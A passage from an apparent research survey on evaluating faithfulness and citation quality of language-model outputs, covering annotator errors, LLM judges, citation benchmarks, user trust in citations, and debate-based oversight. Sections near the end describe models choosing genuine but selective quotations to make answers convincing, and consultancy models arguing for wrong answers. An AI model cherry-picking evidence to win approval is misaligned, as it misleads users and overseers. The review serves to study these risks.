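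An inaccurate judge could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to zero but barely changes the mean. If a judge is wrong about one sentence in ten, it will falsely flag something in 57% of sound eight-sentence summaries. Zhang and colleagues prove that the test remains valid as long as the judge's error rate is below a threshold, which was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two collections, any judge better than chance is accurate enough. One annotator checked 492 sentences by hand, and every judge's error rate was below the threshold, although the worst judge's rate on AggreFact-Other was 28.6%.

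The HaluEval result, based on 20,000 summaries, is statistically the clearest, but it is poor evidence about people because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not human raters, as the dataset's annotator. Most of the evidence about people comes from AggreFact-Other, where the hand-checked errors are more persuasive than the correlations.

Overlooked errors could produce the same pattern as averaging. Suppose raters apply the strict rule but notice each error only half the time. They will reject a summary with one error 50% of the time and a summary with three errors 87.5% of the time, so their labels will track the share of faulty sentences even though nobody is giving partial credit. A clearer instruction could stop raters from forgiving errors but would not help them find the ones they overlook.

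### Errors that the first raters missed

Several teams have gone back over faithfulness datasets whose raters had the source available, and they found many overlooked errors.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined summaries from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained in writing what was wrong with each unfaithful summary. They told a language model to propose as many further errors as it could, then reviewed the proposals themselves. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent, 128 contained at least one error. The reviewers discarded 181 examples that they could not decide on. Two people each labelled the same 150 examples, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73.

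Even the higher count is probably too low. When the team later tested four language models on the finished dataset, the errors they missed most often were true details that were not in the article, like "2016". Annotators replaced some of these details with false ones, such as by moving a protest to a different British city, and GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the false versions. A search that starts from a model's suggestions will therefore tend to miss unsupported statements that happen to be true.

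For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field, and two of them labelled each response independently. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of the marked passages. Yet *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports refined labels that differ from the originals in 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original annotators had marked nothing.

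About a quarter of the 3,540 newly marked passages involve numbers or logic, which annotators can usually settle by checking the source. But 39% are unsupported generalisations and 18% are inferences stated as fact. Those two categories depend on how literally a reader takes the source, so the refined labels may partly reflect a stricter standard rather than only earlier oversights.

Raters also reject text that the source supports. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets and had a group of language models relabel them. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers decided the correct one without seeing either. They found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples, depending on the dataset, with 17% in Maynez and colleagues' summarisation data. In one case, the source called Hillary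 Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" had been labelled unfaithful.

Correcting the labels changed how the nine models ranked. GPT-4 rose from third place to first, and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth. The comparison somewhat favors the language models, because Nahum and colleagues looked for mistakes only where the models had disagreed with the original label. They could not find mistakes that the models and raters shared.

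### Whether training and clearer instructions help

One could object that these projects needed better raters or instructions, and the choice of raters certainly matters. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) asked people to check 96 summaries of short stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, accepted 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork accepted 64%. Nahum and colleagues also tried Mechanical Turk workers without special training, whose agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.07).

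Trained annotators still make many mistakes, at least with long documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave 18 fluent English speakers two rounds of training, with feedback on systematic mistakes. Afterwards, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the second figure should have been about 92% or higher, so they seem to have made some of the same mistakes. The source material averaged 9,300 characters and reached 94,000, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its length was the main difficulty.

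A team can also develop an interpretation that outsiders do not share. In the AIS study, a project lead from the raters' team audited samples of their work and approved 96–99% of the labels, depending on the task. The two experts agreed with the raters much less often.

The two researchers who annotated 222 examples in Nahum and colleagues' study began with a kappa of 0.49 and reached 0.85 after discussing their differences. The increase shows that they could settle most cases, but not that another pair would settle them the same way.

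Subbiah and colleagues ran the most direct test, putting the same summaries through three procedures. In the first, three Upwork freelancers who had passed a pilot exercise judged each sentence separately and justified every objection in writing. This follows the advice of *LongEval* (2023) to have people judge small units, and it should also prevent averaging. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed them until they agreed, which took about ten hours. They had initially been unanimous on only 46% of the summaries. In the third, new freelancers accepted or rejected possible errors listed by GPT-4.

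The sentence-by-sentence labels seemed very reliable, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85, and by those labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. That figure fell to 37.5% after the researchers merged the errors from all three procedures and removed the false ones that GPT-4 had suggested. Of the 60 unfaithful summaries, the freelancers judging sentence by sentence had caught 35 and the researchers 43. Each group had found some that the other missed.

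Many of the missed errors are plain once someone points them out. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband then calls her "Karen". The summary attributes both actions to the same man. Clearer instructions would hardly have helped, because the rule already covered this mistake and the raters didn't see it. Such slips are probably more common with fiction than with, say, a product manual, and 96 summaries is a small sample.

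The freelancers with GPT-4's list caught 50 of the 60, more than either other group, but they also rejected 15 of the 36 sound summaries. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father, and the narrator says that the woman "cursed me to this life". The freelancers accepted GPT-4's suggestion that the summary was wrong to call the narrator a victim of the curse, although they had the story in front of them.

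## What attribution benchmarks show their evaluators

Annotators in the projects above usually had one article or story and could read all of it. An assistant that searches the web may retrieve ten or twenty passages and cite one or two of them after each sentence. Anyone who builds a benchmark for such answers has to choose whether to give the evaluator the cited passage alone, the whole page it came from, every passage the system retrieved, or an open web search.

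### One sentence, several verdicts

In 2024 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs yearly shared tests of search technology, included a question about how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. One system answered, in part, that the age difference had reportedly strained her relationship with John Mayer, who was 11 years older, and had left her feeling taken advantage of. The first passage it cited, a timeline of Swift's relationships, gives the age difference but not the strain or the feeling. A human judge and the language model GPT-4o both judged that the passage only partly supported the sentence.

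Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also print a passage on the same topic from New Idea magazine, which reports both the strain and the feeling. Suppose that the system had retrieved both passages but cited only the timeline. (The original sentence also blames Mayer's reputation as a playboy. Neither passage gives that as a cause, so the example leaves it out.)

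| What the evaluator sees | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|
| The cited passage | Partly supported, or unsupported if the only options are yes and no |
| The whole cited page | Depends on the rest of the page |
| Every retrieved passage, to check the sentence | Supported |
| Every retrieved passage, to check the citation | Supported, but with the wrong citation |
| An open web search | Supported if any reliable page confirms it |

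A model may cite the wrong passage for a sentence that another passage it received supports. The sentence is then faithful, but its attribution is wrong. An evaluator who has only the cited passage will mark the sentence down even though it is faithful, while one who has all the passages but checks only for support will miss the bad citation.

Where a passage is cut from its page can be arbitrary. TREC's passages are ten-sentence windows that start every five sentences, so the missing support may be just outside the window. An evaluator with the whole page would find it, but would have much more to read.

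A web search would confirm the Mayer sentence even if the system had retrieved nothing about Mayer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, FACTS Search, that uses the web indirectly. Three people checked each reference answer with Google, and an LLM judge then compares a model's reply with that answer. The judge doesn't see the search results the model read, so a correct guess scores the same as a correct answer drawn from those results.

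### The TREC 2024 support evaluation

Thakur and colleagues evaluated 45 submissions on 36 questions from recent Bing search logs. The systems drew on a collection of 113.5 million passages and could cite up to 20 of them for each sentence. GPT-4o and human judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each gave every sentence one of three labels.

- Full support means that the passage backs all the information in the sentence.
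- Partial support means that it backs some of the information.
- No support means that it backs none. Sentences without a citation automatically got this label.

People and GPT-4o judged each sentence against only the first passage it cited. Checking every citation would have cost too much, so the organisers chose to cover more questions. The Mayer sentence had three citations, and its "partial support" label concerns only the first. A sentence that combines facts from two passages and correctly cites both will usually get the same label.

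GPT-4o also did not see the rest of the answer. It labelled as fully supported another claim on the same topic, that "this relationship" had inspired the song "Dear John". The cited passage linked the song to Mayer. If the previous sentence in the answer had been about Jake Gyllenhaal, the claim would have been wrong, but GPT-4o would have seen the same text. Raters in the AIS protocol see the earlier conversation for this reason.

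Thakur and colleagues score full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average score over sentences that have a citation, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences. An answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation has a precision of (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and a recall of (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Precision is supposed to penalise superfluous citations, but it can't do so when evaluators read only the first one.

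#### From scratch, or with GPT-4o's label on display

For 22 of the questions, people judged 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages from scratch. For the other 14, they judged 4,165 pairs while seeing GPT-4o's label, which they could keep or change. They agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of the pairs judged from scratch and 72% of those judged with the label shown. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.33 and 0.57 respectively.

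The published breakdown shows where the extra agreement came from.

| Human label compared with GPT-4o's | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| One step apart | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| Full support against no support | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Seeing GPT-4o's label nearly halved the small disagreements but left the large ones unchanged. Anchoring, in which a first suggestion influences a later judgment, would produce this pattern. An evaluator hesitating between partial and full support can keep the label, but will still correct an obvious mistake.

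The comparison can't establish that the labels anchored people's judgments, because the two conditions used different questions, and the 14 may have been easier. The labels may also have legitimately helped people by leading them to check a line they had skipped. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have to assign the same pairs to both conditions at random and include some deliberately wrong labels. Anchoring is a reasonable concern, since Subbiah and colleagues' freelancers accepted false suggestions from GPT-4 with the story open in front of them. The 56% is therefore the better estimate of how well GPT-4o matches people.

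#### Rechecking the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who judged them from scratch. On pairs from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31%. On pairs from the second, the figures were 52% and 37%. The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human judges.

That claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from one extra judge and only from pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge disagreed. It can't reveal mistakes they shared. The three evaluators also seem to have favoured different labels. The NIST judges labelled 47% of the disputed pairs unsupported, GPT-4o labelled about half of them partly supported, and the extra judge labelled half of them fully supported.

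Some of the human mistakes were oversights. One answer stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the passage gave both ages, but the human judge found no support. Other mistakes probably came from judges relying on what they already knew. One judge found full support for a sentence about Harry Styles in a passage that did not support it, perhaps because the judge already knew about the relationship. GPT-4o tended to choose "partial support" when a passage was only on the same theme.

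Errors like these partly cancel out when the labels are used to rank systems. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a shorter version of the study, compares rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. When whole systems were ranked by weighted precision, the tau between GPT-4o's ranking and that of the people working from scratch was 0.88. For individual answers it was only 0.47. GPT-4o's labels are good enough to tell which system is better, but much less reliable for judging whether a particular answer is well supported.

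### Hiding the citation

A citation at the end of a sentence is a hint that the passage and the sentence belong together. *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations* (Xing, Baldwin and Lau, 2025) removes that hint with a protocol called citation masking and recovery.

The researchers started with 100 political claims, each with a verdict and a numbered list of evidence passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. A language model wrote an explanation of why this was false, citing passages by number. The researchers then picked one passage, say number 9, and deleted its number throughout the explanation. Annotators saw the claim, the verdict, all the evidence and the whole explanation, with passage 9 highlighted, and marked every sentence, if any, that should cite it.

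The score compares the annotator's choices with the model's original citations. In the Facebook example, the model had cited passage 9 in one sentence, and the annotator marked that sentence and one other. Precision is the share of marked sentences that had the citation (1/2), and recall is the share of sentences with the citation that the annotator marked (1/1), so F1 is 0.67.

Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated each claim, after pilot rounds and control questions had screened out careless workers. GPT-4's explanations scored an F1 of 0.63 when people selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 selected its own. Explanations by the older Llama 2 scored 0.49 in both cases.

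Unlike a judge with only the cited passage, an annotator using this protocol can find missing citations. If the Swift answer had cited the New Idea passage elsewhere, an annotator looking for that passage's sentences would probably have marked the Mayer sentence too, and precision would have fallen. However, the protocol tests where citations go more than whether they support the text. A sentence with a wrong number will still be easy to match with its passage. If two passages contain much the same information, annotators may mark extra sentences even when the model has cited correctly.

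Xing and colleagues also tested automatic annotators. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the human annotators, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, and the five other language models scored between 0.51 and 0.59. Two entailment models, which judged each sentence without the rest of the explanation, scored 0.34 and 0.29. The researchers attribute the lower agreement to the missing text, which is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in training.

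Replacing people with GPT-4 reversed one of the findings. People had preferred GPT-4's explanations with evidence that GPT-4 had selected, but GPT-4 gave them an F1 of 0.62 with that evidence and 0.69 with human-selected evidence. For these explanations, the change of annotator accounts for the reversal, because GPT-4 checked the same single passage per claim as people had. Xing and colleagues suggest instead that human-selected evidence is better, and that people missed this because they checked only one passage per claim.

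### Showing every retrieved passage

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) gives evaluators the same passages as the answering model. It uses questions that native speakers wrote in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, 250 in each language. Five language models answered them from up to five Wikipedia passages, and annotators decided whether the passages supported each of the 2,322 sentences in the answers.

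Annotators need to see all the passages to judge some sentences. One Hindi question asks which noble gas doctors use to treat cancer, and the model replied that the passages mention no gas for that purpose. The model has no passage to cite for this reply, and an annotator can confirm it only by checking every passage.

Agreement was poor in early pilots. The researchers then added a "challenging to determine" label and a flow chart to guide annotators, and agreement (Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two annotators) reached 0.70 to 0.88 depending on the language. These figures come from only ten answers per language. A language model had also highlighted the sentences most likely to be relevant, so the annotators were probably all looking at the same lines. If the decisive sentence isn't highlighted, every annotator may overlook it.

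Cruz Blandón and colleagues also tested four LLM judges against the finished labels. The judges always had the passages, and the researchers varied only the instructions. GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy rose from 59.7% when it was simply asked for a verdict to 71.6% when its prompt included the annotators' guidelines. The best result for any judge was 72.6%, so evaluators with the complete context and detailed instructions still made many mistakes.

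#### Judging a citation against the alternatives

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, use the full set of retrieved passages to evaluate citations, arguing that a citation's quality depends on what else the model could have cited. A science-fiction script may support a statement about inertia, but it is a poor choice if the system also retrieved a physics textbook. A passage that supports only half a sentence may still be the best one available.

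Their annotators read all ten retrieved passages and worked in three steps.

1. They decided where each statement came from. For 87% of statements it was the passages, and the rest came from the user's question, an earlier part of the answer or the model's own knowledge. Only statements from the passages need a citation.
2. They edited the citations, deleting misleading or redundant ones and adding better ones.
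3. They rated the citations for each statement from 1 to 5.

Additions made up 19% of the editing decisions, with keeping a citation also counted as a decision. An annotator who saw only the cited passages could have noticed that support was missing but could not have made any of these additions. For the Mayer sentence, an annotator would add the New Idea passage and probably give less than full marks. Agreement on the ratings was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha).

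Xu, Qi and colleagues built an automatic version with GPT-4o, and its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings. An older metric, in which an entailment model compares each statement with its cited passages, had a correlation of 0.41. Part of this gap comes from the stronger model, because a similar metric using GPT-4o reached 0.61. The new metric also has an advantage because it follows the same guidelines as the human raters. The study therefore doesn't show how much the uncited passages contributed.

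The ranking of models can depend on whether uncited statements count. Commercial search assistants often show users only the sources they cite, so Xu, Qi and colleagues calculated a separate score that ignores statements without citations. GPT-4o led Llama 3 70B on that score, 0.949 to 0.926. When uncited statements that needed a citation counted against the models, GPT-4o, which had left more of its statements uncited, fell behind Llama 3 70B, 0.898 to 0.909.

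### A whole document in FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding has no citations. Each task consists of a document, a request such as "summarise the outcomes of this study", and an instruction to use only the document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports 1,719 tasks, about half of them private. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the judges receive them in full.

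The current version keeps the tasks from *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) but uses different judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim in it that needs support, and a model's score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. The judges also fail responses that avoid the request, because a model could otherwise score well with vague replies, such as that wind energy "is renewable and clean" but has "some challenges too".

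As of December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed with 69% to 70%, too close to rank. Under the previous judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash had led with 83.6%. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse at the same tasks, so the new judges are probably stricter.

Cheng and colleagues checked the judges against human ratings of 320 responses, and the results imply the following counts.

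| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded responses that the judge caught | 33 of 68 | 46 of 68 |
| Grounded responses that the judge rejected | 42 of 252 | 69 of 252 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Plain accuracy | 76% | 72% |

A judge that passed everything would have had a plain accuracy of 79%, higher than either of the two judges. Both had the entire document, so their mistakes come from how they used the evidence or from errors in the human ratings.

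These error rates also affect the leaderboard. On average, the two judges passed 78% of the grounded responses and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be close to the maximum. The rates can't be the same for every model, because some score below 42%, although the penalty for evasive responses may explain part of that. Small gaps near the top of the table could easily reflect the judges' errors.

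### Testing the judges themselves

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents ContextualJudgeBench, a test for LLM judges made up of 2,000 pairs of responses. The judge receives the user's request, the context and both responses, and has to pick the better response by a fixed order of priorities: whether refusing to answer was appropriate, then faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Each pair differs mainly on one of these points.

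A judge that writes out its choice gets every pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and has to choose correctly both times, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest among the judges in the original study, at 55.3%.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) later reported 75.2% for a much smaller model trained on 4,000 pairs of answers to search questions. The two headline figures are hard to compare because this model gives each response a numerical score, so order doesn't matter and guessing would be right half the time. The results by category are still informative. The table includes Skywork, a scoring model trained on general preferences.

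| Correct choices (%) | o1 | Skywork 8B | RAGferee 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Answerable question, where the answer should win | 96.0 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Unanswerable question, where the refusal should win | 48.4 | 8.0 | 81.6 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4 | 72.8 | 87.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 62.8 | 75.6 |
| All eight categories | 55.3 | 59.4 | 75.2 |

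Later scores may partly reflect training on the benchmark. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains on 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs and keeps 400 for testing. It then drops 27 of those for exceeding a length limit, which removes some of the longest contexts.

### What these benchmarks cannot measure

Kumar and colleagues compared a judge's scores with and without the source. A benchmark that always supplies the source produces only the first set of scores, so it can't show how much the source helped. With the source, their judge had fairly similar scores on FRANK and on HaluEval's summaries, but the source had helped it far more on FRANK.

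An evaluator that is given the context may score well without relying on it. Xu, Bansal and colleagues print a pair of responses about the 2015 NBA draft. The unfaithful one repeats one of its own sentences almost word for word, then claims that the Lakers' second pick in 2015 gave them the first pick in 2018. A judge could reject that response without reading the context. Language models wrote many of the benchmark's other bad responses on request, and the wording may reveal which responses are bad, as it seemed to in HaluEval.

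The two refusal categories partly test whether a judge uses the context. A judge that ignores the context and always prefers an answer to a refusal would score 100% on answerable questions and 0% on unanswerable ones, an average of 50%. Skywork's 92.8% and 8.0% also average about 50%, so it may have been making little use of the context. RAGferee's average of 87% would be hard to reach without using the context, although the two sets of questions come from different datasets and their wording might reveal which ones are answerable.

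Coman and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they retrained their models without the retrieved passages. Accuracy fell from 70–75.5% to 52–57%, not far above chance. The passages therefore matter a great deal in training such a judge, but the two sets of scores come from different models, so they do not show how much an already trained judge gains from seeing the passages.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of LLM judges in systems where several models interact, warns that researchers rarely report what they showed the judge. Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with and without the passages would take little work. The labels already exist, so researchers would only need to run the judge again without the passages, and perhaps once more with passages from an unrelated question to see whether its verdicts change. Human evaluation would take more work because someone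 who has read the passages can't then judge the same answer blind, so each condition would need its own group of annotators.

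## Evidence chosen by the system being judged

When a chatbot answers with a link, the reader can click through to the evidence but may never do so. If it quotes the source instead, the reader sees some evidence, but only the part the chatbot picked. The reader can't tell from the quotation what the rest of the page says.

### What a true quotation leaves out

In the second-floor case, the assistant wrongly replied that its passages gave no way to determine the cost. It could have supported this reply by quoting a passage that said costs vary with the size and age of the house. The quotation would have been genuine and relevant, and it would have made the reply more convincing, even though another passage gave a price per square foot.

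Checking that the quotation is genuine doesn't help, because the same quotation can appear in a source that states a price and in one that doesn't. By Kumar and colleagues' argument, the evaluator will be wrong in one of these two cases. A model trained to have its answers accepted is less likely than a neutral procedure to choose the sentence with the price as an excerpt.

A quotation can prove that a source says something, but it can't show what else the source says. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) give the example of the claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. They also warn about cherry-picking. A quotation from one study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

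Models can learn this kind of selection. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) trained programs to pick the sentences of a passage that would most convince a question-answering model of a given answer. The chosen sentences also made that answer seem more plausible to other models and to people, although every sentence came from the passage. Selection can also be useful, since people could answer questions correctly from these sentences after seeing only about a fifth of the passage.

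### GopherCite's single quotation

Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built GopherCite, an early system that quoted evidence for its answers. The 280-billion-parameter model read pages from a Google search and wrote an answer followed by one quotation, which software forced to match the page word for word. Because the answer came first, the model chose the quotation to fit what it had already written. The researchers did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

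Human raters then judged each answer on two points.

- An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation.
- It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to reject an answer if they needed any further information, or if they happened to know that it was false.

"Supported" therefore mixes faithfulness with factuality, because a rater's own knowledge could overrule the quotation.

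GopherCite's best versions passed on both points for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. The raters clearly read the quotations. When Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to the factual questions with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, only 3.5% passed, compared with 83.5% when the evidence was a paragraph chosen by a person.

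But the raters judged from the quotation and the page's title, so they could not tell whether the rest of the page undercut the answer. The 80% is the share of answers with a convincing quotation, some of which may have been misleading. The reward model, which learned to predict the raters' preferences and guided GopherCite's training, also received only the quotation.

The gap between supported and true was large on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were rated truthful and informative in a separate comparison with the dataset's own answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true.

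Requiring a quotation made this mistake more likely. Hardly any page contains a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the model had nothing to quote in support of the true answer. This problem differs from omission because the quotation itself made clear that the phrase was a slogan.

### Links that few people open

GopherCite's raters were shown the evidence and were expected to read it. Users of a search assistant usually get a citation number or a link, and few follow it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users and found that they clicked a source cited in an AI Overview, the generated summary above the results, in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

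People use references more in studies that ask them to try a chatbot, but the rates are still low. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants used ChatGPT's references at the highest rates, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

People also vary widely in how much they check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants six questions and a chatbot. Participants most often opened none of the chatbot's own links. Eighty-two people checked sources found elsewhere on every question, and 63 never did.

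#### Votes for answers with more citations

If few people open the links, a citation can influence a rating even if it doesn't support the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in ordinary use. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, users put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants at once and could vote for the better answer. The public dataset has 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

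The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that one answer beats another depend on the strengths of the two systems and on differences between the answers. Having x more of some feature multiplies an answer's odds of winning by e^(βx), so a positive β means that voters tend to prefer more of that feature.

| Feature of the answer | β |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
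| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | not significant |

The features are on a normalised scale, so these figures don't translate into votes per extra citation. An increase of one unit on the citation scale multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.23. The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations are very close, so users seem to have rewarded both about equally.

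That comparison is less reliable than the one for the number of citations. It covers only about 800 conversations, and a language model, not a person, judged whether each page supported its claim. If the model often confused the two categories, their coefficients would have moved closer together. Some of the "irrelevant" citations came close to supporting their claims. For example, a claim might go slightly beyond what the page said, and a user might have accepted it even after reading the page.

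The analysis is also correlational. Answers with many citations may draw on more research, and users may have voted for them for that reason. Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't treat votes as a measure of correctness. But a developer who uses such votes to improve a system has little reason to expect the votes to penalise citations that support nothing.

#### Real and random citations

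An experiment can vary the citations without changing the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and asked each for ten questions of their own. They cut ChatGPT's answers to three sentences, randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations, and had participants rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

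The real citations came from a program that searched Google for pages related to ChatGPT's finished answer and attached the top results. ChatGPT had never read those pages, so even these citations weren't sources in the sense used here.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, real citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with real ones.

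The abstract reports that the increase held even for random citations. In this regression, however, random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points (0.39 − 0.27), which is too little to distinguish from chance. The regression also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, so all these differences look more certain than they are.

It is also odd that random citations did worse at all, because participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the rest, real and random citations looked the same, so most of the 0.27-point gap probably reflects chance differences between the groups. Someone who noticed an absurd link might have distrusted later answers too, but the researchers looked for such a drop and found none. The simpler comparison between all answers with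 citations and all those without is more informative. In that comparison, citations added about 0.4 points.

People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Checking a citation meant hovering over its number to see an address, not reading the page. Ding, Facciani and colleagues take the lower ratings as a sign that distrust leads people to check, although seeing a bad link could also lower trust. When people checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

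*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) provides better evidence that bad citations raise trust. In this preregistered randomised experiment on a large sample representative of the US population, links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, significantly increased trust in answers from AI search.

### Reading the passages or the model's explanation

People checking a claim can read the evidence themselves or read a model's account of it, which is quicker. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups. Each worker judged 20 claims about topics on Wikipedia, half of them true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers.

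One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved. A third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT judged whether the claim was true, based on the same paragraphs. The fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits people's accuracy by whether it was right.

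| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people did about equally well with the paragraphs (73%) and the explanation (74%), and the explanation took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation did worse than people with no help.

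Adding the paragraphs did not reliably fix this. Accuracy on those claims rose from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant difference. It was still below the 54% that people reached with the paragraphs alone. People who saw both the explanation and the paragraphs spent about 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably read the evidence. The explanation may have influenced how they read it, much as GPT-4's suggestions misled Subbiah and colleagues' freelancers.

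These results rest on only roughly 70 judgments per group, because ChatGPT was wrong on about four of each person's 20 claims. ChatGPT also tended to be wrong on harder claims, and sometimes the paragraphs lacked the necessary evidence. That can't account for the 35%, though, because people with only the claim got 49% on the same kind of item.

When people who saw only the explanation rejected a wrong one, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation said a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial was false, then gave facts that showed it was true. Like a blind judge's search for inconsistencies, this method works only if the model contradicts itself.

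Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and newer models probably make fewer such slips. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if the person was initially unsure. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Both experiments measure whether people can tell true claims from false ones, so a person who rejected a claim that ChatGPT had faithfully taken from a mistaken paragraph would have counted as correct.

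### Judges who cannot read the passage

A judge who hasn't seen the source can still question someone who has read it. Researchers who study AI supervision use this arrangement because hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to imitate a future in which models know more than the people overseeing them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested two arrangements using reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

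- In a debate, two language models read the story and argue for opposite answers over three rounds.
- In a consultancy, a single model that has read the story argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks it questions.

The judge never sees the story. The models can quote from it, and a program marks each quotation that matches the text exactly. The transcripts have the same 900-word limit, while a typical story is about 7,000 tokens long.

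| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% |

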